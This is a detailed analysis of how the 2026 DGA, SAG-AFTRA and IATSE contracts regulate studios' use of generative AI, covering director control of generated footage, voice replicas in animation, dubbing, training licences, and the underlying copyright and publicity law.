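Under the new rule, a production's use of generative AI, "or any technology", does not weaken a director's existing creative rights. DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights*, a guide for directors of television episodes, sums this up as "footage is footage", meaning that the director acts as the director whether a camera or a computer creates the images. The rule adds to the right to be consulted on AI, which was already in *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2025).

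How much the rule is worth depends on the older rights, because the DGA describes the 2026 memorandum as a set of changes to the 2023 contract. Three of those rights, in DGA's *Basic Agreement of 2023* (2023), matter most here:

- **One director.** The exceptions are for teams, second units and some added scenes.
- **Consultation.** The company must consult the director on creative decisions at every stage.
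- **The director's cut.** The director prepares a version of the film before the studio starts changing it. On a cinema film this takes up to ten weeks, or one day for every two scheduled days of shooting if that is longer.

An older clause on the director's cut mentions CMX, an early electronic editing system, and provides that no editing technology, "whether now known or not", can reduce the director's right to make that cut. The 2026 rule applies a similar principle to the creation of images.

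It is not obvious how some of the older rights apply to a scene that a computer generates, because they are tied to principal photography, the main period of filming. The director must be physically present during principal photography, and the time for the director's cut runs from the end of it.

Studios may still be able to overrule directors on AI-generated footage, although the guild said in its announcement that the deal "establishes Director's control over AI-generated footage", and TheWrap also used the word "control". The 2023 contract makes the employer's decision final "in all business and creative matters", as long as the employer meets its other obligations. If generated footage is to be treated like any other footage, that rule covers it too.

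### AI shots ordered after filming

Suppose a director has finished all 60 scheduled days of shooting on a disaster film. The studio then decides that the film needs twelve AI-generated shots of a ferry capsizing instead of a scene in which two characters describe the accident.

The director has the right to direct the new shots. Under the 2023 contract, a director who has completed the scheduled photography may direct any additional scenes "to be photographed". A studio could have argued that this didn't cover a generated ferry, because it isn't photographed, and given the whole job to an effects company. The 2026 rule should defeat that argument. An effects artist may still operate the software, but the director decides how the ferry rolls, where the imaginary camera is and which versions are good enough.

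If the director is busy on another film, the studio can use a substitute, who must give the director a chance to discuss the work. The parties renewed the 2023 rule that the substitute must be a person.

Before doing any of this, the studio must consult the director about adding the sequence and about using AI to make it. The director might reply that the conversation is more frightening than the ferry. The studio must consider that objection in good faith, but may still order the shots. It can't dismiss the director for objecting, because a director who has directed all the scheduled photography can be replaced only for "gross willful misconduct". If the director refused to work on the ferry shots, though, the studio could presumably hire somebody else for them.

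Nobody may interfere while the director is preparing the director's cut, so the director could leave the ferry sequence out of that version. The decision on whether to keep it then passes to the person with "final cutting authority", whom the studio must name in the director's deal memorandum, a short document that records the terms of the job. Unless the director has negotiated that authority, the studio can put the sequence back. The director may attend the later editing and comment on it, and the studio may not market its version as the "Director's Cut" without the director's agreement.

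| When the studio orders the shots | What the director gets | Who decides whether they stay |
|---|---|---|
| During filming | Consultation and the right to direct them | The studio, after the director's cut |
| During the director's cut | The same, with no interference in the cut | The director, for that version only |
| After the director's cut | Consultation and an offer to direct them | The person with final cutting authority |
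| For a later version of a cinema film | An offer to direct them for at least half the original daily rate | The studio |

A clause on stunts could give the director more control. The studio needs the director's consent to add a stunt to the shooting script, although the director cannot withhold it unreasonably. If AI-generated footage is treated like any other footage, the director could claim that a generated leap from the ferry is a stunt. The studio would answer that the clause is about danger to real people, and an arbitrator might well agree.

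Television directors are in a weaker position. The director of a one-hour episode gets four days for the director's cut, according to the DGA's guide to post-production, and may be shooting another series by the time the studio wants new material. If so, the director can't use the right to direct added scenes and gets only a conversation with the substitute.

### Disclosure before the director signs

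The 2026 contract also requires a studio to tell a director, during employment negotiations, whether and how it will use AI on the project. Studios already had to disclose the script, the budget summary, the creative staff hired so far and any existing film they plan to use.

Disclosure partly fills the gap that the 2023 terms left for AI used before the company hires a director. If the studio has already generated designs for half the film, the director can now learn of this before accepting the job. A sought-after director could then make signing conditional on fewer generated scenes, while a first-time director can only accept or decline the job, but will at least know what the studio has generated.

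The duty is less useful if a studio hasn't decided whether to use AI. An executive who honestly says in January that there are no plans for AI can still order the ferry shots in November. The director would then have to rely on consultation, which covers changes to anything the studio disclosed earlier.

### The skills programme

Employers will pay for a new "skills enhancement" programme to train DGA members to use AI. It should be running by the end of 2026, according to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*. Neither the guild's announcement nor TheWrap's account of the deal gives the cost, so it is unclear from them whether the studios have agreed to fund a few workshops or serious retraining.

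The accounts also differ on who the programme is for. The Miami Herald and Jackson Lewis describe it as help for directors, whereas the term "DGA members" would also include assistant directors and unit production managers. The broader reading would make the programme more valuable, because those members do more routine work that could be automated.

Training is useful even to a director who dislikes AI, because knowing what a video generator can do helps them direct its output or tell a producer that a promised shot won't work. But the parties renewed the letter containing the 2023 restrictions on members' own use of AI, so a director who finishes the course may still need the studio's permission to use the software on a film.

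### Assistant directors and unit production managers

"Footage is footage" does little to protect the rest of the directing team. Software can already help them with tasks that don't produce footage, such as breaking down a script, grouping scenes by location and recalculating costs when an actor falls ill.

The main protection for these workers is still the 2023 requirement to give their customary duties to a person. They also have some claim to consultation. According to the DGA's highlights of the 2023 deal, a company must consult "the Director or other DGA-covered employees" when it uses AI on creative elements. The clause on directors' rights lists scheduling with casting, locations and set design, so a first assistant director could argue that scheduling is a creative element and that a studio must discuss AI scheduling software before imposing it. The list leaves out budgeting, so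 a unit production manager would have a harder case.

The director can also help a first assistant director directly by choosing them for a cinema film or long television film, within the budget. If a unit production manager is hired later, the employer makes the choice after consulting the director. Neither right guarantees how many weeks the job lasts, so software that shortens planning could still reduce a first assistant director's pay.

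Suppose filming the ferry for real would have taken four days in a water tank, with a first assistant director running the set and a unit production manager paying the bills. If the studio generates the footage instead, the director still directs, but the assistant director may lose four days' work. The person rule might not help, because there is no set to run. The studio could say that it has removed the duty rather than given it to a machine.

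### Does authority protect jobs?

Directors' authority does protect their own jobs to some extent. Without the new rule, a studio could have treated generated scenes as effects work and taken more of each film out of the director's control as the software improved. Under the rule, even a film made entirely by computer should need a human director if the company has signed the contract. Lindsay (2026) reported in *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections* that Nolan later praised the "excellent language and guardrails" the two sides had negotiated.

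The strongest doubt is whether the deal protects guild members other than directors. Studios have little reason to oppose keeping one director per film, since a single salary is a small part of what they might save with AI. The savings come from fewer shooting days, which means less work for assistant directors and unit production managers. In its statement on the vote, the AMPTP said the deal contained "strong job protections". That description is hard to accept for the AI terms, which set no minimum number of jobs or days.

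The guild tried to create work for its members elsewhere in the contract. The studios promised to send senior executives to Washington to lobby for a federal tax credit, and accepted limits on when someone with another job on a television series, such as its lead actor, may also direct it. TheWrap observed that the guild had few ways to create work through bargaining. A tax credit might help an assistant director more than any of the AI terms, but the studios can only promise to lobby for one because Congress would have to pass it.

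A director's authority may also fail to protect other crafts, because the director may want to use AI. Under the directors' contract, a director has a creative right to choose an AI-generated harbour over a designer's drawings. In June 2026 the Art Directors Guild, whose members design sets, criticised Martin Scorsese for comments supporting AI in film production, according to The Express Tribune's *Martin Scorsese criticised by Art Directors Guild over AI use in filmmaking* (2026).

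The contract could even make it harder for those crafts to protect themselves. In it, the studios promise not to negotiate with another union any term that infringes directors' creative rights. If set designers asked for a veto over generated backgrounds, the studios could reply that they had already promised the directors not to grant one.

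## July to December 2026: the contracts that followed

By July 2026 the writers, actors and directors all had studio contracts running until 2030. Cartoon voice actors, visual effects workers and film crews work under other contracts, so the AI terms from that spring did not automatically apply to them. Over the next five months SAG-AFTRA extended its new film terms to television animation. IATSE, the crews' union, won a first contract for visual effects workers at Apple, but the AI terms in it date from 2024.

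### Voice actors in television animation

SAG-AFTRA has two animation contracts with the AMPTP, one of them for basic cable. On 17 September, the two sides reached a tentative agreement on both (First Comics News, *SAG-AFTRA and AMPTP Reach Tentative Agreement on Animation Contracts*, 2026). Members ratified them on 29 October with about 95% in favour (Ray, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, 2026). The AMPTP put approval of the previous contracts at 95.52%, so voice actors have been much more united about their deals than film actors were in 2023.

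The new contracts match the film deal's 3% annual raises and expire on the same day, 30 June 2030. If talks go badly that year, voice actors and film actors could strike together.

Lang (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* that the deal adds the AI improvements from the 2026 film contract and keeps the AI terms written specifically for animation. Those terms date from the previous contracts, which members ratified in March 2024. The parties had adapted them from the 2023 film rules, changing what made little sense for a performance that nobody sees.

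### Replicas of a voice that nobody recognises

The film rules cover a replica if people can recognise the performer in it, but voice actors often have to sound like someone or something else. SAG-AFTRA (2024) explained in its summary of the earlier animation contracts that a character voice might not be recognisable as the actor's, so the parties replaced the recognisability test.

Suppose an actor plays a squirrel in a squeaky voice, and the studio uses the recordings to build a replica. It counts as the actor's replica if contracts or other business records show that the actor's voice was used to build it. Even if the studio lowered the pitch and used the replica for a bear, it would still need the actor's consent. Video game performers wanted the same test in 2025 but did not get it.

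A different test applies when a studio builds the replica independently, for example from old episodes of another company's show. The replica must be identifiable with the role, meaning that it sounds like the character. A copy of the squirrel voice is covered if the new character sounds like the squirrel, but the bear probably would not be. The actor therefore has less protection against a studio they never worked for, and they are also least likely to see that studio's records.

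The test is also unclear for characters that outlast their actors. If three people have voiced the squirrel in turn, a replica could sound exactly like the squirrel without identifying any one of them, and the union's summary does not explain who would have to consent. The dispute over Darth Vader in *Fortnite* involved a similar problem under a different contract.

Studios also need consent to put a performer's name into a prompt for a synthetic voice. In film, the rule applies only if the prompt also includes a major facial feature. SAG-AFTRA obtained the same change in a separate three-year contract with Nickelodeon in 2025. The union describes the rule as covering performers' names and doesn't mention characters' names. A studio might avoid the rule by asking a generator for a character, such as "the squirrel", though the result could then count as an independently created replica because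 it sounds like the role.

| Situation | Film and television contracts | Animation contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made through a job | Protected if the performer is recognisable | Protected if records link it to the actor |
| Replica made independently | Must seem to be an identifiable performer | Must sound like the character |
| AI performer based on nobody in particular | Notice if it plays a human role | Notice for any role |
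| Prompt with a performer's name | Consent if the prompt adds a major facial feature | Consent |

The earlier contracts made a smaller change to residuals. If a replica is an actor's only performance in a programme, the calculation must reflect what the actor earned as well as the time they spent performing, because generating a replica's lines may take the actor no time. The union's twice-yearly AI meetings with producers must also cover systems for tracking replicas, because the test based on records would be hard to use without them.

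### Synthetic voices and the film test

The film rule on synthetics covers only human roles. Applying it to cartoons would have exempted much of the work, so the 2024 animation contracts dropped the words "human role". Those contracts require a producer to notify the union and bargain whenever it uses a synthetic voice instead of a voice actor.

Animation also avoids the largest gap in the film rule, the exception for generated figures with a human voice, because a cartoon actor's whole job is recording the lines.

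It is less clear how the film contract's 2026 test of "significant additional value" works in animation, because it too covers only human roles. If the animation contracts repeat that wording, the test would protect the actor who plays the father in a cartoon family but not the one who plays the dog, though the producer would still have to give notice about the dog. Lang's account does not settle the point, but the union could argue that the parties already rejected the distinction between human and non-human roles in 2024.

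If the test does apply, it should be hard for producers to pass. Voice recording involves none of the dangerous or impossible scenes that they cite in film. A synthetic voice also has no obvious advantage over a replica, because software can distort both equally freely, so cost may be the only argument producers have left.

The film contract's clearer definition of "scripted" could also be more useful in animation than in film, because writers often change a cartoon after the actors have recorded it. Under the film wording, a studio can't rewrite a joke after an actor's last session and then claim that a replica may speak it without consent because the new line matches the script.

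### Dubbing could pay the original actor

Dubbing an American cartoon for broadcast abroad usually removes the original actors' performances. SAG-AFTRA's 2024 summary cites this as a reason the formula for foreign streaming residuals uses lower percentages for animation than for live action. The 2026 deal raises the percentage for the largest foreign services from 39% to 41%.

AI dubbing can make an American actor appear to speak Japanese. The producers confirmed in the 2024 talks that the actor earns any applicable residuals when a studio shows such a version. The 2026 film contract gives actors the right to refuse this dubbing, starting with productions that begin photography in July 2027. Animation has no photography, so its contracts would need another starting point, such as the first recording session.

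A voice actor may therefore have good reason to agree to an AI dub. It keeps their voice in the foreign version, which a human dub would replace, and can earn them residuals. The Japanese actor who would have recorded the part loses the work. If AI dubs become common, SAG-AFTRA could also argue that the main reason for the lower percentages no longer applies.

These terms bind only companies that have signed the contracts. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Television Animation Agreements 2023*, a one-page guide for members, much of the voiceover industry is non-union and has "zero A.I. protections". A studio that makes a cartoon outside the contract can generate its characters' voices with AI without telling anyone.

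### Netflix has two contracts

SAG-AFTRA reached a tentative agreement with Netflix on a stand-alone contract on 17 November. Netflix has signed the common film and television contract, and has also had its own contract with the union since 2019. Fuster (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract* that the union wanted a separate contract because Netflix's business differed from that of the older studios.

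The announcement included no AI terms because the union was withholding the details until its national board voted. The previous Netflix deal, from 2022, suggests what to look for. It addressed issues such as how many series an actor could work on at once and residuals for stunt performers, and extended coverage to voice actors who record dubs.

Those dubbing actors are directly exposed to AI, and the film contract's consent rule does not protect their jobs. A rule on dubbing jobs suits Netflix's own contract better, and the union could find it easier to win one by bargaining with a single company. It would still have to persuade a company that releases programmes in many languages to give up some of the savings from AI dubbing.

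### Visual effects workers at Apple

IATSE announced its first contract with Apple Studios around the start of October. In the announcement, reproduced in Labor Heritage Foundation's *Apple Studios Visual Effects Workers Secure First IATSE Contract*, union president Matthew Loeb said the contract gave the visual effects workers "protections as new technology changes the industry". *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract* (Lang, 2026) reports that the AI terms are the same as those in IATSE's main contract with the studios.

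Apple can therefore tell these workers to use AI, but it can't make them write prompts in a way that displaces a colleague. IATSE negotiated those terms in 2024 for a wide range of crafts, including costumers and camera crews, but visual effects workers are much closer to the technology.

The unit included witness camera operators, who film a set from extra angles so that effects artists can later work out where everything was. If Apple bought software that could work out those positions from the main camera's footage alone, nobody would have to write a prompt, so the prompt clause might not help the operators. IATSE could still demand negotiations over the effect on employees.

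The unit is also small. When the campaign began in June 2024, it had 17 in-house workers on six productions, and a supermajority had signed cards asking for IATSE. Apple did not recognise the union voluntarily, so the workers held an election that August and voted 12 to 0 in favour. The contract took about two more years, and it does not cover artists at outside effects companies that Apple hires. Moving work to one of those companies may be easier than automating it.

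The contract is part of a longer campaign in a field that historically had little union representation. IATSE had already won first contracts for visual effects workers at Marvel, at Walt Disney Pictures and on the *Avatar* films. On-set effects workers from several *Star Wars* productions joined the union in July 2026 (Ray, 2026, *‘Star Wars’ On-Set Visual Effects Workers Unionize With IATSE*). In August, remote workers at the animation studio DreamWorks ratified their first contract by a 97% vote (Robinson, 2026, *Organizing success*).

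For workers like these, getting any contract is a bigger change than moving from the 2024 AI terms to the 2026 ones. Apple's annual increases in minimum pay will follow those in IATSE's main contract, so the next round of studio talks will also affect this unit's pay.

### IATSE prepares for 2027

ABC News' *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal* reported in 2024 that the crews' studio contract has a three-year term, so it should expire in the summer of 2027. IATSE will be bargaining while the writers, actors and directors are under contract until 2030. The studios will probably ask the crews for a four-year contract as well, which would fix their AI terms until 2031.

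On 26 October IATSE (2026) appointed Jillian Arnold to a new post, Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer. Arnold was elected president of a local union for sound, video and projection workers in 2020 and chaired IATSE's AI subcommittee during the 2024 talks, so she knows both the equipment and the compromises behind the current contract wording.

The post covers both the United States and Canada. John Lewis, IATSE's director of Canadian affairs, warned that companies employing union members in both countries might use some AI technologies in one place and not another. A stricter American rule could encourage a studio to do its AI work in Vancouver, so the union has a reason to seek similar terms in both countries.

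On 4 December IATSE (2026) announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that works on trustworthy AI. They will study how AI affects the jobs, privacy and working conditions of entertainment workers, and develop practical ways to protect them. Ziyaad Bhorat of Mozilla complained that most of the technology industry's efforts in Hollywood had focused on "studios and marquee talent", and said the change would happen "below the line", the film industry's term for the crew.

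Neither announcement mentions the 2027 talks, but the research could be useful in them. The studios have repeatedly resisted AI rules by arguing that the uses were still hypothetical. A record of which jobs software has already changed would help answer that argument, particularly because the prompt clause depends on showing displacement. The two organisations have not said when they will publish, and a study published in late 2027 would be too late for this round.

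### Why disputes over the AI clauses can stay private

The writers' AI terms took effect in May 2026 and the film actors' in July. SAG-AFTRA expects a dispute over a synthetic performer to take about a month, so several could have been completed by December. Outsiders can't easily tell how many there have been, because the whole process can take place without anything becoming public.

The process starts with a notice from the producer to the union. The notice may describe a film that the studio hasn't announced, and the Association of Talent Agents' summary mentions no duty to publish it. If the union persuades the producer to cast an actor, the public sees only the finished film. Talks about a training licence take place under confidentiality agreements.

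Unions and studios settle many grievances before a hearing, and arbitration is private. Disputes are more likely to become public when one side goes to a public body. SAG-AFTRA's complaint about Darth Vader became known because the union filed a charge with the NLRB and announced it. A studio that asked a court to overturn an arbitrator's award would also create a public record.

This secrecy matters more for the 2026 terms than for an ordinary pay rule because, as TheWrap observed, some of the actors' protection depends on how the union handles real uses as they arise. The union has an incentive to publicise an award that punishes a studio and to keep quiet about one that excuses a studio on weak grounds, so a lack of news is poor evidence that studios are obeying the clauses or have stopped trying to use synthetics.

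## One film under three contracts: why the protections differ

Because disputes over the AI clauses can stay private, the clearest way to compare the guilds' protections is to apply their wording to one film. Suppose a studio that has signed all three contracts makes a historical film about a siege and starts shooting in September 2027. It uses AI in six ways:

- It generates a first draft of the script and hires a writer to rewrite it.
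- It makes a replica of a supporting actor, who plays a captain, for scenes the actor never filmed.
- It generates the face, body and voice of a messenger who resembles no real person.
- It generates the main battle.
- It uses replicas of the actors' voices to dub the film into Korean.
- It sells an outside company a licence to train a public AI system on the script and the finished film.

### Six uses of AI

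"Silent" in the table means that the contract's AI terms do not address the use, although another clause or labour law might.

| Use of AI | Writers' contract | Actors' contract | Directors' contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Disclosure to the writer and pay for a full screenplay | Silent | Disclosure during hiring talks |
| Replica of the captain | Silent | Consent, and pay unless the actor's fee covers the work | Consultation |
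| Synthetic messenger | Silent | Notice, bargaining and proof of "significant additional value" | Consultation |
| Generated battle | Silent | Depends on who appears in it | Consultation and the right to direct it |
| Korean dub | Silent | Consent | Possibly consultation |
| Training licence | Notice, and a meeting on request | Notice, and a meeting on request | A duty of transparency |

None of these rules forbids a use outright. The rule on the messenger comes closest, but a studio can satisfy it with a good enough reason. The actor playing the captain can refuse a replica, but if the studio asks at hiring, it can cast someone who agrees instead. For the first draft, the law firm Akin's guide *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* confirms that a producer may give a writer AI-generated text to work from.

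The contracts set a fixed minimum payment for only two of the six uses. At the rates in force until May 2027, the writer would earn at least $126,899 for rewriting the AI draft. If the studio hired the captain's actor by the day and used the replica in place of four days' work, the actor would earn about an extra $5,300. OnLabor's *Hollywood Unions Take on AI and Win*, a labour-law blog post written before the full text came out, said the rule pays actors as if they had been on set. That is right for this actor but not for a star, whose fee usually covers the replica too. The training licence could bring the studio more than both payments combined, and no contract guarantees anyone a share of that money.

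The battle is the hardest case under the actors' contract. If the studio fills the field with copies of extras it has scanned, it needs their consent and must first hire people up to the daily limit. If a generator invents the soldiers, they are not copies of anyone, but the union could argue that each one is a Synthetic in a human role. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) exempts the digital "non-human characters" that producers have customarily made without actors. That exemption would cover an army of skeletons but not human soldiers. The studio could answer that a tiny figure on a distant hill gives no clear impression of being a performer. The union's argument seems good for a soldier whose face fills the screen but poor for the thousands in the background.

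The director's position is simpler. The DGA's guide for television directors lists special effects and choreography among the decisions that require consultation, and an AI-generated battle involves both.

The Korean dub needs the actors' consent only because shooting starts after the cut-off of 1 July 2027.

### A producer that has not signed

If the producer has not signed any of the three contracts, the rules in the table do not apply. Only general law and the terms individuals negotiate for themselves limit its use of AI.

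Particle6, the British company that created Tilly Norwood, released a comedy sketch in 2025 with an AI-generated cast and a script by ChatGPT. The 2026 terms bind only companies that have signed the union contracts. If one of them made a similar sketch, it would have to notify the actors' union about any synthetic performer in a human role and justify using it. It would owe the writers' guild nothing for the script, because the pay rule applies only when a company gives AI text to a writer.

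A company that has not signed the union contracts can still have trouble hiring well-known writers and actors, because their unions forbid members to work for it. This puts pressure on a company that wants a famous actor but not on one that wants no actors, so the contracts are weakest against the producers that rely most on AI.

A company's own employees can also form a union, as visual effects workers at Marvel Studios did in 2023. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, tells companies not covered by the industry contracts to plan for bargaining over AI, since AI may soon reduce working hours or displace some kinds of workers.

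### Text, faces and authority

The obvious explanation for the differences is that the three guilds' members supply different things. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the 2023 writers' and actors' contracts took different approaches partly because the writers' union was trying to protect written content, while the actors' union was trying to protect voice and likeness.

Several people can work on the same script in turn, so the writers needed a rule about who counts as the first writer. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* quotes Mike Schur, a television writer on the guild's bargaining committee, who worried that the studios might soon say "we don't need you". A rule that a machine's draft does not count as the first draft addresses part of that fear. It would do nothing for the captain's actor, who needs to be able to refuse to be copied. The director needs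 authority over the battle, however the studio makes it.

Actors and writers supply different things, which also helps explain why the actors were more willing to accept AI in return for payment. SAG-AFTRA made clear in 2023 that it did not want to ban AI entirely, because its members could profit from licensing their images. An actor can earn money from a replica while working on another film. A writer has nothing quite like that to sell, since copyright does not protect a writing style and a studio needs no licence to ask for a thriller that imitates a particular writer. It made sense for the writers to start by seeking limits on what studios could do, and for the actors to ask for consent and a fee.

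Television animation is a good test of this explanation because it has the same union and employers' association as film but involves different work. For animation, the two sides dropped the film contract's recognisability test for replicas made through a job, and its limit to human roles. This is what we would expect if the rules depend on the type of work.

The differences between what writers and actors contribute to a film do not explain their contracts' terms on AI training. A script and a performance are very different, but the writers and actors have almost the same clause on training licences. An actor also supplies the same face to an advertiser as to a studio, yet an advertiser needs the union's consent to train AI on a performance and a studio does not.

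Assistant directors and unit production managers get the directors' terms because they belong to the same bargaining unit. Their work includes planning, scheduling and budgeting, which a director's authority over images does not protect.

### Who owns a script and who owns a face

Copyright law puts American writers in a weak position before bargaining starts. If an employee writes a script as part of the job, the law treats the employer as its author. Such a script is a work made for hire, a category that can also include scripts a studio commissions for a film.

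*Intellectual Property Law as Labor Policy* (Tang, 2025) traces how American employers came to hold copyright in their employees' work. The first American copyright statute, in 1790, gave copyright only to authors, who could then sell it. In 1909 Congress allowed an employer to hold the copyright from the beginning, and the 1976 Act spelled out which works qualify. Most other countries have no such rule. Even when writers own a work at first, they usually transfer the rights to a larger company for a share of the proceeds, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Copyright Developments in the Law*.

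Tang interviewed writers during the 2023 strike and found that they rarely thought about copyright. One writer on a hit television show considered it irrelevant to the job because the studio owned everything. The guild's contract uses residuals and separated rights to restore part of what writers lose under copyright law. The writer of the siege film can therefore earn money when an airline shows it, but generally can't stop the studio from licensing the script to an AI company.

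Studio ownership has exceptions. Victor Miller wrote the screenplay for *Friday the 13th* under the guild's contract, and the producers argued that this made the script a work made for hire. In 2021 a federal appeals court disagreed, because copyright law defines an employee more narrowly than labour law does. Miller could therefore use a rule that lets authors cancel old transfers of copyright, and he recovered the American rights to the screenplay. A studio selling a training licence for a script like that might no longer own all the rights it was selling.

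#### Rights in a likeness

Performers start from a better position because many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their identity. California's Civil Code covers a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness when someone uses them in advertising or on products. New York has a similar law for advertising and trade.

These older laws were an uncertain defence against a replica inside a film, because the First Amendment protects films more strongly than advertisements. In 2018 a California appeals court rejected a claim by the actress Olivia de Havilland over a television series in which another actress played her without her permission. A replica is harder for a studio to defend because it copies the person's actual face or voice, but an actor would have had to go to court to find out whether the laws protected them. The 2023 contract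 gave actors a clearer rule and a private hearing to enforce it.

California and New York have since passed laws on replica contracts, both effective 1 January 2025. These laws can make a contract term unenforceable if it lets a company use a replica in place of work the person would have done without giving a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. The film contract has used the same phrase since 2023, and SAG-AFTRA supported the California law, so the union seems to have carried its contract language into state law.

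These statutes came after the 2023 replica rules, so they cannot explain them. They also add little protection for the actor playing the captain, because they generally do not affect a contract if a union agreement already covers replicas or the person's own lawyer negotiated the terms. They most help non-union performers who sign a company's standard form without advice. Another California law, passed in 2024, helps the families of dead performers. A company that puts an unauthorised replica of one in a film can owe at least $10,000, with exceptions for uses such as satire and documentary.

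#### What the law leaves unexplained

Ownership helps explain why a replica requires the consent of the actor who plays the captain, while the writer can't veto a training licence. But the law usually treats directors and writers much the same, because the studio owns the work of both, so ownership can't explain why writers obtained rules on pay and credit while directors obtained a right to be consulted.

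The law also doesn't explain why the actors' contract covers the messenger. Nobody owns the likeness of a figure who resembles no one, so a contract that merely followed the law would not cover it. The actors won a rule anyway, because the messenger takes a job that an actor might have had.

Ownership does not determine the terms on training either. Advertisers usually own their commercials, as studios own their films, but in 2025 they agreed not to train AI on those commercials without the union's consent. The studios could have made the same promise, but the unions did not persuade them to give up the strong starting position that ownership gave them.

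#### Copyright gives writers some leverage

Copyright law gives writers some protection because American courts have refused copyright to a work that AI generated without human involvement, a position a federal appeals court upheld in 2025. A studio that films a script written entirely by AI may therefore be unable to stop others from copying the text. Tang argues that this rule is why studios have to employ writers to keep their rights.

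The writers' contract would not stop the studio from filming the siege film's AI draft exactly as the software produced it.

Tang thinks the legal basis of the rule is fragile. The lower court relied partly on the word "person" in the 1909 Act, even though that Act also allowed a company to be an author. Tang would openly defend the rule as a protection for workers instead of trying to identify something uniquely human about creativity. That would be a more honest reason, though a court might reply that Congress has to make that choice.

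According to Tang, the Motion Picture Association, which lobbies for the major studios, told the US Copyright Office that someone who writes prompts should be able to obtain copyright in the result. The Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone are not enough. If the studios eventually won this argument, the pay rule for AI drafts would remain, but a studio could avoid it by filming the draft without hiring a writer and would still own the script.

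### Bargaining power and the order of talks

In 2023 the writers went on strike for 148 days and the actors for 118, while the directors settled in June without a strike. The writers' strike probably explains much of the gap between their terms and the directors' that year. The studios accepted most of the writers' pay and credit rules during the strike, and the directors' contract had no equivalent rules.

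Strikes explain less of the actors' protections. The studios publicly accepted the principle of consent to replicas within days of the actors' walkout. The rest of the strike mattered more for the details, such as who must consent on behalf of a dead actor. In 2026 the actors gained further AI terms without striking, including the test for synthetic performers and the requirement of consent to dubbing.

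Some common arguments about Hollywood's bargaining power apply to every guild, so they can't explain the differences between them. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* emphasises that the writers bargain with all the major studios together, but so do the actors and directors. Tang discusses how a few large companies that buy most creative work can hold down what they pay. In 2022 a federal court blocked a merger of two book publishers for that reason. Studio mergers could weaken writers, actors and directors in the same way.

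Average income doesn't reliably show how long a union can hold out, either. Writers in the film and video industry earned an average of $136,690 in 2022, according to Brookings. Tang cites an actor on SAG-AFTRA's negotiating committee who said that 87% of the union's members earned less than $26,000 a year. Both unions still struck for months, though the figures aren't directly comparable because many SAG-AFTRA members do little acting in a given year. A better measure would be how much income each union's working members could afford to lose, which neither figure shows.

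The order of talks explains the contracts' similarities better than their differences. The writers settled first in 2026, and the actors and directors then got the same four-year term and their own versions of the licence clause.

The dates don't prove that the writers negotiated the licence clause first, though. The actors talked to the studios for five weeks before the writers began, and may have discussed training then. SAG-AFTRA says the actors' 2023 contract committed both sides to start negotiating on generative AI six months before it expired, which may be one reason the actors went first in the 2026 round.

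Settling first does not guarantee better terms. In 2023 the directors settled first and got weaker AI terms than the writers. In 2026 they settled last and obtained a rule that generated footage counts as footage, which neither of the earlier deals would have given them. The studios had a pattern to follow for the length of the contract, but no obvious one for who should direct a computer-generated battle scene.

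### What each union put first

A union can't press equally hard on every demand, and the guilds entered the 2026 talks with different needs. The writers had to rescue their health fund, which the WGA calls "a key focus" of the talks. The directors also wanted health money, as well as jobs and security as AI spread. The actors wanted better rules on digital replicas, terms on synthetic performers and a merger of two pension funds.

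The results partly fit these priorities. The Association of Talent Agents lists twelve changes to the actors' AI terms. The writers' main addition to their contract language is a single paragraph on training licences, in WGA's *2026 MBA MOA* (2026). The directors' gains mostly concerned authority, information and training in new skills.

However, counting changes can be misleading. The actors' 2023 rules on replicas were long and full of exceptions, so they needed more fixes. Several of the twelve changes close a specific gap, such as the one on replicas made without a scan. The writers' rules were shorter and may have needed fewer small corrections. A single paragraph guaranteeing the writers a share of licence income could have been worth more than most of the actors' changes.

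Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, describes the same division of interests. It says the actors' 2026 terms tighten protections for performers, while the writers' terms provide a way to monitor what companies do with AI and with scripts. It expects unions to keep combining demands about AI with wider ones about pay, consent and preserving their members' work.

That last point helps explain why the writers' AI article is so short. Some of their protection is elsewhere in the contract. The guild was worried about studios "piling more work onto fewer writers" even before AI became a common tool, according to its magazine, Written By. In 2023 it won minimum staffing for television series, which applies whether a studio saves labour with AI or asks people to work faster. The directors also went beyond their AI terms to support jobs, getting the studios to lobby for a federal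 tax credit.

The unions' priorities are a poor explanation for what they failed to get. The writers wanted payment for training licences but got only a meeting, and the actors' deal has no "Tilly tax" on synthetic performers. Concluding from these results that the unions cared less about payment would be circular. They may have valued other gains more, but the studios also had to agree.

### Uses that did not yet exist

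The studios have long been reluctant to accept rules on technology they have not started using, according to TheWrap. This reluctance has a sound basis in labour law, because the employer often benefits when a contract does not address an issue.

In Bloomberg Law's *Striking Hollywood Writers Have Few Options to Stop AI Creep* (2023), Sharon Block, director of Harvard Law School's labour centre, expected that employers could adopt AI and would have to bargain only over its effects on workers. Catherine Creighton of Cornell University compared adopting AI to a cookware company's decision to make pans instead of pots, which is up to the company, not the union.

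A union could argue that a studio using software to write the same kind of script is still in the same business, much as the cinema chain that dismissed its projectionists was still showing films. But the union would have to wait until the studio acted and then win a legal case, whereas with a contract term it would have an answer sooner.

Unions therefore have to bargain over technology that may not exist yet. Lisa Kresge, who studies technology clauses at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bloomberg Law that more unions were asking employers for advance notice and that some had obtained a role in choosing the supplier. Notice is an attractive compromise because a company can agree to it without knowing what the technology will be worth. This helps explain why the actors' 2023 contract set a price for replicas, which productions were already making, but required only notice and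 bargaining for synthetics.

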